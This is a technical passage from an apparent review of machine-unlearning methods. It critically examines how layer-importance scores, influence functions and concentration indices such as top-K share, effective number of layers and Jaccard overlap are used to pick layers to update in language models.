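Adding up the weight scores gives a layer score:

$$\sum_{i \in \ell} S_i \propto \theta^{(\ell)} \cdot g_f - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_r \cdot g_f.$$

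The last dot product equals the product of the two gradients' norms and the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it combines the quantities that FOM-UL and SLUG measure separately. Scores of +3 and −3 cancel in this sum. WAGLE selects weights by the absolute value of their scores, so $\sum |S_i|$ matches the method more closely.

Jia and colleagues select the highest-scoring weights in the whole model, then report the share selected within each layer and module rather than either sum. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, they found that early-to-middle layers were important. Within layers, the method selected more weights from the MLPs and the attention value and output matrices than from the query and key matrices.

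A layer's share of the selected weights reveals little about concentration, because WAGLE usually worked best when it selected between 80% and 95% of all weights. Suppose it selects 80% and all layers have the same number of weights. Even if it selects every weight in the top quarter of layers, those layers hold only 25/80, or 31%, of the selected weights, barely more than the 25% they would hold if the selection were spread evenly.

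The weight scores appear to help. Jia and colleagues combined NPO with WAGLE on TOFU and compared it with NPO on all weights and on a random selection of weights. Average forgetting was almost the same, at 0.960, 0.958 and 0.955 on a scale where 1 is best. Average performance on material to be kept was 0.619 with WAGLE, 0.562 with all weights and 0.423 with the random selection. On WMDP, the model scored 50% on a test of general knowledge after NPO with WAGLE, compared with 38% when NPO updated every weight. These gains come from freezing a small minority of weights, so they are weak evidence for freezing three quarters of the layers, as FIT does.

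### Influence functions, layer by layer

WAGLE's second term has the form of an influence function, with the same simplified Hessian. An influence function estimates how the loss on one text, $x'$, would change if another text, $x$, had carried more or less weight in training. In the form used by Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, it is

$$I(x, x') = \nabla L(x')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x).$$

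Giving $x$ slightly more weight would move the trained parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$. The dot product of this direction with the gradient on $x'$ gives the change in loss on $x'$. A positive value of $I$ means training on $x$ helps the model predict $x'$. For unlearning, $x$ could be a passage from the forget set and $x'$ a question about it.

The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries. The usual simplification keeps one block $H_\ell$ for each layer and sets everything outside these blocks to zero. The inverse then also consists of one block per layer, and the influence becomes a sum:

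$$I(x, x') = \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L(x')^{\top} H_\ell^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L(x).$$

Each term estimates how much of the effect of $x$ on $x'$ passes through the weights of one layer. The entries set to zero describe how changing the weights in layer 5 alters the gradient in layer 6. They are generally not zero in a transformer, because layer 5's output reaches layer 6 through the residual stream. The split into layers therefore depends on ignoring interactions between layers.

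Vitel and Chhabra compare three ways of approximating each term:

- TracIn replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients. The original method also adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training.
- Cosine divides that dot product by the lengths of both gradients.
- DataInf keeps an approximate Hessian. Its error is smaller when there are few parameters, which suits LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes small added matrices instead of the full weights.

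If $x$ and $x'$ are the same text, a layer's TracIn term at one checkpoint is its squared gradient norm. For a single passage, ranking layers by this "self-influence" therefore gives the same order as ranking them by gradient norm, so agreement between the two rankings does not independently confirm either one.

When $x$ and $x'$ differ, the terms can have opposite signs. If three layers contribute +4, −3 and +1, the total influence is 2, and the first layer accounts for 200% of it. Absolute values give shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, but they sum to 8 rather than to the text's influence of 2. A small total can also hide large effects in individual layers. A claim that a few layers account for most of the influence should therefore specify whether it uses signed or absolute terms. This problem arises in practice. Vitel and Chhabra found only weak correlations between the scores that early,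 middle and late layers assigned to the same training examples, and they conclude that layers often compensate for one another.

### Which layers give reliable influence scores

Computing and storing gradients for every layer takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often calculate influence from a few layers, commonly only the last. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues for using the word embeddings instead, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first transformer layer.

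Their argument concerns cancellation between training examples within one set of weights $W$. They measure it with the ratio

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \lVert \nabla_W L_c(x_i) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over saved checkpoints, $i$ over training examples, and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The numerator adds up how hard each example pushes the weights, and the denominator measures how far they move. Suppose 51 examples push a weight up by one unit and 49 push it down by one unit. The weight moves by 2 while the pushes total 100, which gives a ratio of 50. Yeh and colleagues argue that such a weight gives nearly every example a large influence score even though it hardly changed during training, so it makes the important examples harder to pick out.

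They first tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. They calculated influence from one layer at a time, removed the training examples with the strongest influence on a test article, retrained the network and recorded the change in its score for the correct topic. Removing helpful examples should lower that score and removing harmful ones should raise it.

| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
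|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave better results, but four layers of one small network are too little evidence for a general rule. Using all layers worked about as well as using the embeddings alone.

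The larger experiments used BERT, an early transformer. In one, Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier on 50,000 online comments, some of them toxic, and chose 40 test comments. For each test comment, they removed between 10 and 100 influential training examples and retrained the model ten times per setting. When they computed influence from the embeddings, removing helpful examples lowered the score for the correct class by 0.100 on average, and removing harmful ones raised it by 0.149. When they used the last layer instead, the changes were only 0.013 and 0.023. The BERT experiments compared only the embeddings and the last layer. Yeh and colleagues also limit their finding on last-layer cancellation to models trained to produce a single classification score, and warn that it may not hold for text generation, which unlearning in language models usually targets.

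Vitel and Chhabra tested the cancellation argument on four newer or larger models. They corrupted part of the training data in eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned the models on these datasets. They then calculated each training example's influence separately from the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head, which turns the final vector into a class label. For each set of scores, they removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. They repeated every configuration with ten random seeds.

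The embeddings again showed the least cancellation. In Mistral 7B, their average ratio was 3.5, compared with 16 to 18 for the attention layers and 20.5 for the head. But the ratio did not predict which layers would work best. Its rank correlation with final accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3 across the reported models and methods. The share of corrupted examples among the 30% removed was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 when the influence scores were averaged.

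They also prove by counterexample that weights with high cancellation can improve influence scores. Suppose a corrupted training example has a gradient of −5 for some weight and a clean one has a gradient of +5. The gradients sum to zero, so the cancellation ratio is infinite. But if a test example has a gradient of +1 for that weight, TracIn gives influences of −5 and +5, which separate the two training examples. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so the weak correlations are the main evidence against the cancellation ratio.

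Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are better than the embeddings. Their results by model are more mixed. The win rates below are the share of matched comparisons in which a configuration gave higher accuracy than another:

- In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, DataInf did best on layers 8–15, with a win rate of 0.71. Layers 0–7 were almost level at 0.69.
- In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the best results came from layers 7–13 with Cosine and from layers 0–13 with DataInf.
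- In RoBERTa-Large, the late layers 18–23 did best, with a win rate of 0.70 for DataInf.
- In Llama-3.2 1B, the best configuration, DataInf on layers 4–7, had a win rate of 0.64, the same as removing examples at random.

The evidence against relying on the embeddings is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular group of layers. The two papers also tested different uses of influence. Yeh and colleagues removed a small number of examples to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed almost a third of the training set to improve overall accuracy. Embeddings could therefore work well for tracing single predictions but poorly for cleaning a dataset. Vitel and Chhabra also calculated cancellation at one checkpoint instead of over the whole of training.

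Both papers tested whether a layer's gradients identify the right training examples, not which layers to update. An engineer who receives a deletion request already knows which text to remove, and a layer that identifies that text well may still be a poor place to edit. The results help mainly with choosing which layer to use for computing influence scores. Synthetic data such as TOFU offers a way to check that choice, because the experimenter knows which profile the model learned each answer from and can test whether a layer's influence scores identify that profile.

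### Averaging, ranking and voting

The best layer also depends on how the analyst combines scores. Vitel and Chhabra compared the usual average with two alternatives. Their Rank method orders the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up the positions. Their Vote method gives $k$ votes to the least influential training example in each ordering, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero.

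Suppose three layers give one training example influences of −1, −1 and +10, and give another 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 2.7 and 0, so averaging marks the second example as more harmful. But two of the three layers score the first example lower, so Rank and Vote mark the first as more harmful. These methods prevent a single layer with large gradients from determining the result, but they ignore how strong each effect is.

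On Mistral 7B, voting raised the win rate of DataInf on layers 0–7 from 0.69 to 0.84 and moved TracIn on the classification head from 12th place to joint first. Under averaging, the head had been among the worst sources of influence scores, so that conclusion depended on how the scores were combined. Voting made Cosine worse on the same model. Rank and Vote also discard validation examples that the model gets wrong, while the plain average keeps them, so some of the improvement may come from that filter.

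The same choice arises when someone combines layer scores over a forget set. A passage with gradients a hundred times larger than the rest can determine which layers have the highest average score. Ranking the layers within each passage and then combining the ranks gives every passage equal weight. If the two procedures select different layers, a few passages may be producing the apparent concentration.

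## Measuring how concentrated the scores are

Two simple indices can show how much of the total score the highest-scoring layers hold. Calculating them requires a score for each layer, not just a list of the top-scoring layers.

### Top-K share and the effective number of layers

The top-K share is the fraction of the total score that the $K$ highest-scoring layers hold:

$$C_K = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in T_K} s_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} s_\ell},$$

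where $T_K$ is the top-K set and $n$ is the number of layers. If all layers score the same, the share is $K/n$.

The effective number of layers doesn't depend on a choice of $K$:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_\ell s_\ell\right)^2}{\sum_\ell s_\ell^2}.$$

If $m$ layers have equal scores and the rest score zero, the effective number is $m$. It ranges from 1, when one layer has the entire score, to $n$, when all $n$ layers score the same. Economists apply the same formula to market shares to find how many firms of equal size would make a market as concentrated as the real one.

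| Scores of the 32 layers | Share of the top eight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Eight layers at 1.1, the rest at 1 | 27% | 31.9 |
| Eight layers at 10, the rest at 1 | 77% | 13.1 |
| One layer at 100, the rest at 1 | 82% | 1.7 |

If the same eight layers score highest in the first two rows, a method that updates the top quarter of layers selects the same ones in both. In the first row, however, those layers score barely higher than the others, and the 24 frozen layers hold 73% of the total. The third row is a reason to report both indices. Its top-eight share is close to the second row's, but one layer holds 76% of the total, and the other seven in the top eight are tied with the layers left out.

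The top eight of 32 layers always hold at least 25% of the total, so a share above 25% is not by itself evidence of concentration. Suppose that masking any layer changes the loss by a random amount drawn from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, so that no layer matters more than any other. Because FIT takes the absolute value of each change, the top eight would still hold about half of the total on average, with an effective number of about 21. A top-quarter share of 50% would therefore be weak evidence of concentration for a score like FIT's, unless the same layers ranked highest when the analyst repeated the measurement on other samples of the same data.

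Both indices require non-negative scores. GROM's score is a difference, so it can be negative, and the total can be close to zero even when individual scores are large. An analyst can take absolute values or keep only the positive scores, but should say which. FOM-UL's ratios are positive, but their sum has no clear meaning, and one layer with a tiny retain gradient can account for most of it. It is better to compute the indices separately on FOM-UL's forget gradients and retain gradients.

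Measured concentration also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring gradient norms leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores look more concentrated. In the second row of the table, scores of 10 and 1 become 100 and 1, which raises the top-eight share from 77% to 97% and lowers the effective number from 13.1 to 8.5. One reason to use squared norms is that they add up across layers to the squared norm of the whole gradient, so each layer's share is a fraction of that total. Plain norms and leave-one-out scores don't add up in this way. A share of norms from one paper can't be compared with a share of squared norms from another.

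With many requests, the analyst can either compute the effective number for each request and average the results, or average the scores first and compute the effective number once. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, eight layers score 10 and the others score 1 for each request, but the eight are chosen at random each time. The effective number is 13.1 for each request. If the scores are averaged over all requests first, every layer ends up with about 3.25 and the effective number is close to 32. If the two methods give matching results, the requests have their top layers in common. If the second result is much higher, the scores are concentrated in different layers for different requests.

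Some papers use "concentration" for something other than layers. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for memorised content in a model's hallucinations, meaning generated claims that trusted evidence does not support. It measures how concentrated the MLP attribution is for single tokens, and finds that concentration rises sharply for tokens that lack support and that the model does not produce consistently. The method then selects the same fraction of MLP neurons in every layer, so the selection can't show whether some layers matter more than others.

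### FIT's histogram of selected layers

The claim that layer scores concentrate on a few layers rests mainly on FIT. Xu and colleagues tested the method on five models: Yi-6B, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They built a benchmark, PCH, from 600 texts written by GPT-4o. A third of the texts are invented personal records, a third imitate copyrighted research papers and code, and a third are harmful material such as misinformation. They randomly split the texts into a forget set and a retain set of 300 each.

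Each deletion request is a single text, so a full run has 300 requests. In a 32-layer model, FIT updates eight layers for each request. Xu and colleagues chose this 25% ratio by comparing forgetting and retained performance at several percentages on Llama-3-8B, so it doesn't mark a point where the scores drop off.

For every model except Qwen3-14B, they write that attribution concentrates in "compact, request-specific modular regions". Their evidence is a histogram of how often FIT chose each layer.

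How often a method selects each layer doesn't measure how concentrated the scores are. FIT selects eight layers for every request, whatever their scores, so after 300 requests the histogram for a 32-layer model contains 2,400 selections, an average of 75 per layer. If the same eight layers always score 1.1 and the others score 1, the histogram is as peaked as possible, with 300 selections for each of those eight layers and none for the rest, although the scores are almost flat. If a random eight layers score 10 on each request and the others score 1, the histogram is nearly flat, although the top eight layers hold 77% of the total score every time.

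The histogram measures how much the layers selected for updating overlap across requests. The table gives four possible patterns, where A and B are sets of eight layers with no layer in common.

| Pattern over 300 requests | Histogram | Average number of layers shared by any two requests | Average number shared by consecutive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same eight every time | 8 layers at 300 | 8 | 8 |
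| A random eight every time | 32 layers at about 75 | 2 | 2 |
| A for the first 150 requests, then B | 16 layers at 150 | 4 | Almost 8 |
| A and B 150 times each, in random order | 16 layers at 150 | 4 | 4 |

The last two patterns produce the same histogram but have different explanations. If B replaces A halfway through, the cause may be that 150 rounds of unlearning have changed the model. Random alternation between A and B could happen even if the model hasn't changed, because PCH mixes different kinds of text, and invented addresses may depend on different layers from imitation source code. The histogram doesn't depend on the order of the requests, so it can't show whether the top layers stay the same over time.

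The third column of the table, unlike the fourth, follows from the histogram alone. If a method chose layer $\ell$ in a fraction $f_\ell$ of the requests, two requests drawn at random both include that layer with probability $f_\ell^2$. The average number of layers they share is therefore

$$\sum_\ell f_\ell^2.$$

With 16 layers at 150 out of 300, this is $16 \times 0.5^2 = 4$. (The formula allows the same request to be drawn twice, which makes almost no difference with 300 requests.) Anyone with the bar heights can calculate this number and compare it with 8 for identical selections and 2 for random ones.

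A more peaked histogram means that requests share more of their selected layers, so the selection is less "request-specific". At the extreme, FIT would choose the same eight layers for an invented address and a piece of code. A flat histogram would fit the phrase better, but random noise in the scores would also produce one.

A mixed pattern could still support part of the claim. If FIT always chose the same four layers and drew the other four at random from the remaining 28, two requests would share 4.6 layers on average. Four bars would reach 300, and the other 28 would be at about 43. "Request-specific" would then describe half of the selection, and we would still need to check that the varying half depends on the text rather than on noise.

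Access to the scores would resolve most of this. FIT already computes 32 scores for each of 300 requests, or 9,600 per model, to choose the layers. A reader could use them to calculate the top-quarter share and the effective number for each request, repeat the calculation on the average scores, and compare requests in the order they arrived.

### Causal tracing on general facts

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, make a similar claim using a different kind of score. Their method rewrites the output matrices of the MLPs in three layers, so that a prompt about a fact to be forgotten leads to a neutral output such as an end-of-text marker. To choose these layers, they ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual prompts from Meng and colleagues and averaged the effect of restoring each layer's MLP output. They concluded that the effects in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct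 and Qwen3-4B are "concentrated within some continuous layers".

These prompts are general facts, not the forget set. The tracing therefore identifies layers that help the model recall facts of this type, and the choice of layers doesn't depend on which facts someone wants to delete. That may be adequate for the main experiments, whose forget sets also consist of short factual statements and questions. One of them, MCF, comes from the same earlier work as the prompts. It is much less clear that the same layers would matter for a chapter of a novel. The finding also can't show that each request has its own compact set of layers, since Lin and colleagues did not trace requests separately.

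The location of the peak depends on the token. In the two Llama models, restoring the MLP output at the last token of the subject has the most effect in the bottom layers, while restoring it at the last token of the prompt has the most effect in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues first tried editing the bottom layers, but this seriously damaged the model's general abilities, so they edited the middle layers instead.

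An index of concentration can change for the same reason. Suppose five early layers split the whole effect equally at the subject's last token, and five middle layers equally split an effect of the same total size at the prompt's last token. The effective number is 5 at either position, but 10 when the analyst adds the two sets of scores. A claim about concentration based on causal tracing should therefore state the token position. "Some continuous layers" also describes a curve. The top-K share at each position would allow a comparison of the three models.

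The success of the edits does not confirm that the tracing found the right layers. In an experiment with 50 facts from MCF on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the model still gave the original answer, on a scale where 0 is best. ZeroUnlearn scored 0.4, while NPO scored 17.0 when it updated the same three layers and 16.4 when it updated all parameters. ZeroUnlearn's low score therefore came from the type of edit, since restricting NPO to those three layers did not make the model forget more.

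### The EAP-IG ranking and overlap by chance

Sadhu and colleagues ranked the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by EAP-IG, using 50 examples from the forget set. Counting layers from 0, the top five are 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29, and the next five are 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17. Their method updates only these ten.

Like any top-K list, this ranking doesn't show how concentrated the scores are. If all 32 MLPs had the same total, any ten of them would hold 31% of the overall score, and the order of the layers doesn't show how far the top ten's actual share is above that.

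The ten listed layers form three unbroken runs, 14–17, 19–21 and 29–31. Ten layers chosen at random from 32 would form about seven runs on average, and three or fewer only about once in a thousand draws. Neighbouring MLPs therefore tend to have similar ranks, which is evidence that the ranking is not pure noise. However, the late run may partly reflect the larger number of edges that lead into late layers.

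Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which matches the middle layers in the list. Sadhu and colleagues describe this finding correctly in their review of earlier work, but they misread it as showing that later MLPs store facts when they say it is consistent with the high rank of layers 29–31.

They also note that one of their baselines, gradient ascent restricted to layers 14–16, updates layer 14, and they call this "partial cross-method agreement". To judge how meaningful such agreement is, an analyst needs a measure of overlap and an estimate of how much overlap would occur by chance.

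The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of layers in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap is 0 for sets with no layer in common and 1 for identical sets. Two sets of eight layers drawn at random from 32 have an average overlap of 0.15. About 8% of such pairs share four or more layers (an overlap of at least 0.33), and about 1% share five or more.

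Two sets of different sizes cannot have an overlap of 1. Layers 14–16 share one layer with the EAP-IG top five, for an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14. All three are in the top ten, for an overlap of 3/10, or 0.30, which is the highest possible for sets of three and ten. The agreement with the top ten is therefore better than the remark about layer 14 suggests.

The following estimate of chance is not from the paper and uses only the published ranking. The baseline's three layers are adjacent, so a fair comparison slides a window of three adjacent layers along the model. In 32 layers the window has 30 possible positions:

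- In 9 of the 30 positions, the window includes at least one of the top five layers. An agreement like the one on layer 14 would therefore occur by chance 30% of the time.
- In 4 of the 30 positions, the window lies entirely within the top ten. These are 14–16, 15–17, 19–21 and 29–31. The stronger agreement would therefore occur by chance 13% of the time.

Neither result is unusual enough to count as validation. The 13% result is suggestive, and similar agreement on several other models would be worth taking seriously.

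Treating the three layers as independent draws makes their overlap with the top ten look more surprising than it is. All three would be in the top ten only 2.4% of the time, which many readers would accept as significant. But the baseline's layers and the EAP-IG top ten both come in runs of adjacent layers, and two sets made of runs tend to overlap either a lot or not at all. For longer lists, an analyst can account for these runs by shifting one list along the model by a random number of layers and recalculating the overlap many times.

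ZeroUnlearn allows a second comparison on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lin and colleagues edit layer 19, among others, and that layer is also in the EAP-IG top five, where a layer chosen at random would be 16% of the time. But they also found an early peak at the subject's last token, whereas the EAP-IG top ten includes no layer below 14. The two papers used different facts and different scores, so both measurements could be correct, and which layers count as important in this model depends on how someone measures them.

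Jaccard overlap also depends on the choice of K, as the change from 0.14 to 0.30 shows. It is especially unreliable when scores are nearly flat. If eight layers score 1.1 and the rest score 1, an error of 0.1 in each measurement is enough to replace several of the top eight, so the overlap between two measurements of the same model can be low even though the scores barely differ. If the top eight score 10 instead, the same error doesn't change which layers are in the set. The overlap between two top-K sets is therefore hard to interpret without the top-K share of each.

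## Testing whether concentration is a measurement artefact

A few layers can hold most of the total score for reasons unrelated to the forget set. They may matter to every text, contain more weights than other parts of the model, or have noisier gradients. Masking can also understate a layer's importance if later layers compensate for it. An analyst can test each explanation with a further measurement.

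### Layers that matter to every text

Masking certain layers ruins the model's predictions on any input, so these layers score highly on every forget set. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi call them cornerstone layers. Removing just one usually reduced a model to random guessing, while removing any other layer made little difference. Mixtral-8x7B was an exception and kept some of its performance on five of six tasks.

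These layers often lie at the two ends of the model. *ShortGPT* (2024) removed one layer at a time from Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B and found that the initial layers and the last one mattered, while many middle and later layers did not. In Llama-2-7B, removing the last layer raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's MLP raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention module raised it to 7.65. *ShortGPT* suggests that the last MLP works as part of the model's output stage.

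Other models have a different pattern. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) masked each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M. Counting from 0, masking layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, masking layer 1 raised it by 2,737%, and masking layer 0 had no measurable effect. Perplexity exaggerates the contrast between layers 11 and 1. The effect of masking layer 11 is 23 times that of masking layer 1 in perplexity, but only about twice as large in loss (about 6.5 and 3.3 per token). FIT's score uses the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

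Some of the pattern depends on the input. *TELL-TALE* (2025) found that removing early layers cut accuracy on commonsense questions to almost zero, but removing layer 3 of a Llama model improved its results on a set of hard arithmetic problems. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also removed single layers and found that the sharpest drops in mathematics and coding came at different depths in different model families. By contrast, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same profile for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, with strong effects only at the first and last layers. A forget-set profile will therefore usually combine a general pattern with one specific to the forget set.

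An analyst can test whether the concentration is specific to the forget set by scoring the same layers on retain data and on unrelated text. If the profiles have the same shape and share seven of their top eight layers, the concentration is mostly general. Only the layers that rank much higher on the forget set than on the other texts remain of interest.

The control text should have a similar starting loss to the forget set. Suppose the loss per token is 0.1 on a memorised passage from the forget set and 3.0 on ordinary text, and that masking a layer makes Llama-3-8B assign equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The loss rises to about 11.8 on both texts, so the layer scores 11.7 on the memorised passage and 8.8 on the ordinary text. The layer appears specific to the forget set only because the starting loss was lower there. TOFU's retained profiles make a good control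 because the model learned them in the same fine-tuning run as the profiles to be forgotten. Wikitext is a weaker control for WMDP.

### The scale of the residual stream

Each module reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. In Llama models this copy is

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

apart from a learned factor for each entry, where $d$ is the number of entries in the stream $h$. If masking an earlier layer changes the stream by a small vector $\delta$ at right angles to $h$, the module's input changes by

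$$\Delta n \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The same $\delta$ therefore has a larger effect where the stream is short. The stream tends to grow longer with depth because every layer adds to it. Suppose the embedding and each layer's output have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Layer 1's output then has 71% of the length of the stream that enters layer 2, while layer 32's output has only 17% of the length of the final stream. Masking layer 1 would disturb the next layer's input much more than masking layer 32 would disturb the final output, even if neither layer stored anything about the text. Real models differ from this example if later layers add longer vectors, so the lengths of each layer's output and of the stream it joins are worth measuring.

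Gradients also depend on scale. The factor $1/\lVert h \rVert$ also appears in the derivative of $n$, so the gradient that flows back through a module is larger where $\lVert h \rVert$ is small. The scale of the weights matters too. Llama MLPs have two input matrices and one output matrix. If we multiply one input matrix (the "up" projection) by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10, the model computes the same function, but the gradient for the input matrix becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for the output matrix ten times larger. If each gradient had a norm of 1 before the change, their combined norm rises from 1.4 to 10, which could move the layer to the top of a ranking.

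Scaling the input matrix up tenfold and the output matrix down tenfold leaves masking scores the same. SLUG's importance score, which divides the gradient norm by the weight norm, rises a hundredfold for the output matrix and falls a hundredfold for the input matrix, a larger change than in the gradient norm alone. A tenfold imbalance is unlikely in a trained model, but smaller ones would distort rankings in the same way. Multiplying each matrix's gradient norm by its weight norm gives a score that this rescaling does not change. This product measures how sensitive the loss is to a given percentage change in the weights. If a ranking stays the same when this score is used instead, it does not depend on this kind of imbalance.

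Normalisation can also hide the effect of masking. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the correct token's logit when an experimenter ablates an attention head in the last layer and nothing after it can respond except the final normalisation:

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

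Here $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head shortens the stream by 2%, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The logit should fall by 0.5, but the formula gives a change of $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, because dividing by a smaller normalisation factor amplifies the rest of the stream and offsets more than half of the loss.

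Rushing and Nanda measured this in one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The residual stream became shorter on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output from another text. Zeroing shortened the stream most consistently, and FIT zeroes whole layers. The control is to store the normalisation factors from the intact model, keep them fixed while masking each layer, and compare the resulting layer ranking with the original one.

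### Parameter counts, and a study of image classifiers

A squared gradient norm is a sum over weights, so a component with more weights tends to have a larger one. The layers of a language model usually have the same number of weights, so this effect does not bias comparisons between layers, but it does bias comparisons between components of different sizes. In Llama-3-8B, a layer's attention module has about 42 million weights, its MLP has 176 million, and the embedding matrix has 525 million. If all gradient entries were equally large, the MLP's squared norm would be 4.2 times that of the attention module.

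Ablation raises the same problem. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results in which removing eight MLPs from a Mistral model lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.534, while removing eight attention modules lowered it only to 0.697. MLPs therefore matter more per module. But MLPs may also be much larger. Mistral 7B has the same layer dimensions as Llama-3-8B, and if the tested model does too, eight of its MLPs hold about as many weights as 34 attention modules, which is more attention modules than the model has. The comparison therefore doesn't show which type matters more per weight.

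Size also affects the most detailed study of gradient concentration in unlearning, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* by Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026). It concerns image classifiers, not language models. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with an input stage, four groups of layers and a classifier head, on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then used SalUn to make it forget one class of images at a time. SalUn updates only the weights with the largest forget gradients, which in this study were half of all the weights.

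Before unlearning, the last two groups and the head held about 92% of the squared norm of the forget gradient on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. The retain gradient had almost the same distribution, with 95% and 79% in these late layers. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the concentration is a general property of the trained network and does not come from the forget set. The retain measurement supports the second claim well.

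However, their data suggest that most of the concentration reflects layer size. On CIFAR-10, the last group supplies 71.5% of the weights SalUn selects, and SalUn selects 47.6% of that group. Since SalUn selects half of all weights, the group must hold $0.715 \times 0.5 / 0.476$, or 75%, of the network's weights. The same calculation gives 19% for the third group and almost nothing for the head, so the late layers hold about 94% of all weights. If every weight had an equally large gradient, these layers would account for 94% of the squared gradient norm, which is more than the measured shares of 92% and 81%.

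Habbati and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights mattered. They ran the same unlearning procedure on the weights SalUn selected, on a random half of the weights and on all weights, using ten classes and three random seeds. On CIFAR-10, all three versions stopped the network from predicting the forgotten class, but the class remained equally recoverable from the network's internal features. A simple test that used five example images identified 93.2% of the other images of the forgotten class after SalUn, 93.9% after the random selection and 93.6% after updating all weights. For a network retrained without the class, the figure was 41.5%. Statistical tests confirmed that the three versions differed by less than five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, this test was too noisy to show whether the versions were equivalent, but they were equivalent when tested with a linear classifier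 trained on the features.

They explain this by gradient concentration, meaning that every selection works mainly on the same late layers. The size of those layers alone would produce the same result, since about 94% of a random half of the weights is also there. They also froze the last group and the head, which left a quarter of the weights trainable. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, so changing the output did not require updating the layers with most of the gradient.

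On CIFAR-10, the selections for two different classes shared about 57% of their weights (an average Jaccard overlap of 0.397), while two random halves would share 50% (0.333). Habbati and colleagues also describe these selections as highly overlapping and the method as effectively class-agnostic, but a class-agnostic method would pick nearly the same weights for every class. The low overlap could mean that each class has its own weights or that noise largely determines the selection. Computing the selection twice for the same class, on different images, would distinguish these cases.

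For language models, the study's lasting contribution is its design, a comparison of a retain gradient, a random selection and a full update under equal conditions. The 92% figure doesn't apply to them, because a ResNet's groups get larger with depth and transformer layers don't.

### Sampling noise

An analyst who computes a gradient on a sample of $B$ passages measures the average of $B$ separate gradients. If the passages are independent, the expected squared norm of this average is

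$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $g$ is the true mean gradient and $V$ is the variance of the single-passage gradients, summed over all weights in the layer. The cross terms average to zero, but the squared errors do not. A noisy layer therefore scores too high on average, and averaging over more samples of the same size does not remove the error.

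Suppose layer A has a true squared norm of 0.010 and a variance of 1.0, and layer B has a true squared norm of 0.015 and a variance of 0.2. With 50 passages, the expected measured squared norms are 0.030 for A and 0.019 for B, so A wrongly ranks first. With 1,000 passages, they are 0.011 and 0.015, so B correctly ranks first.

This error is especially likely with memorised text. Training stops near a point where the mean gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual passages can still point in different directions. The first term is then tiny, and the ranking may mostly reflect which layers have the most variable gradients.

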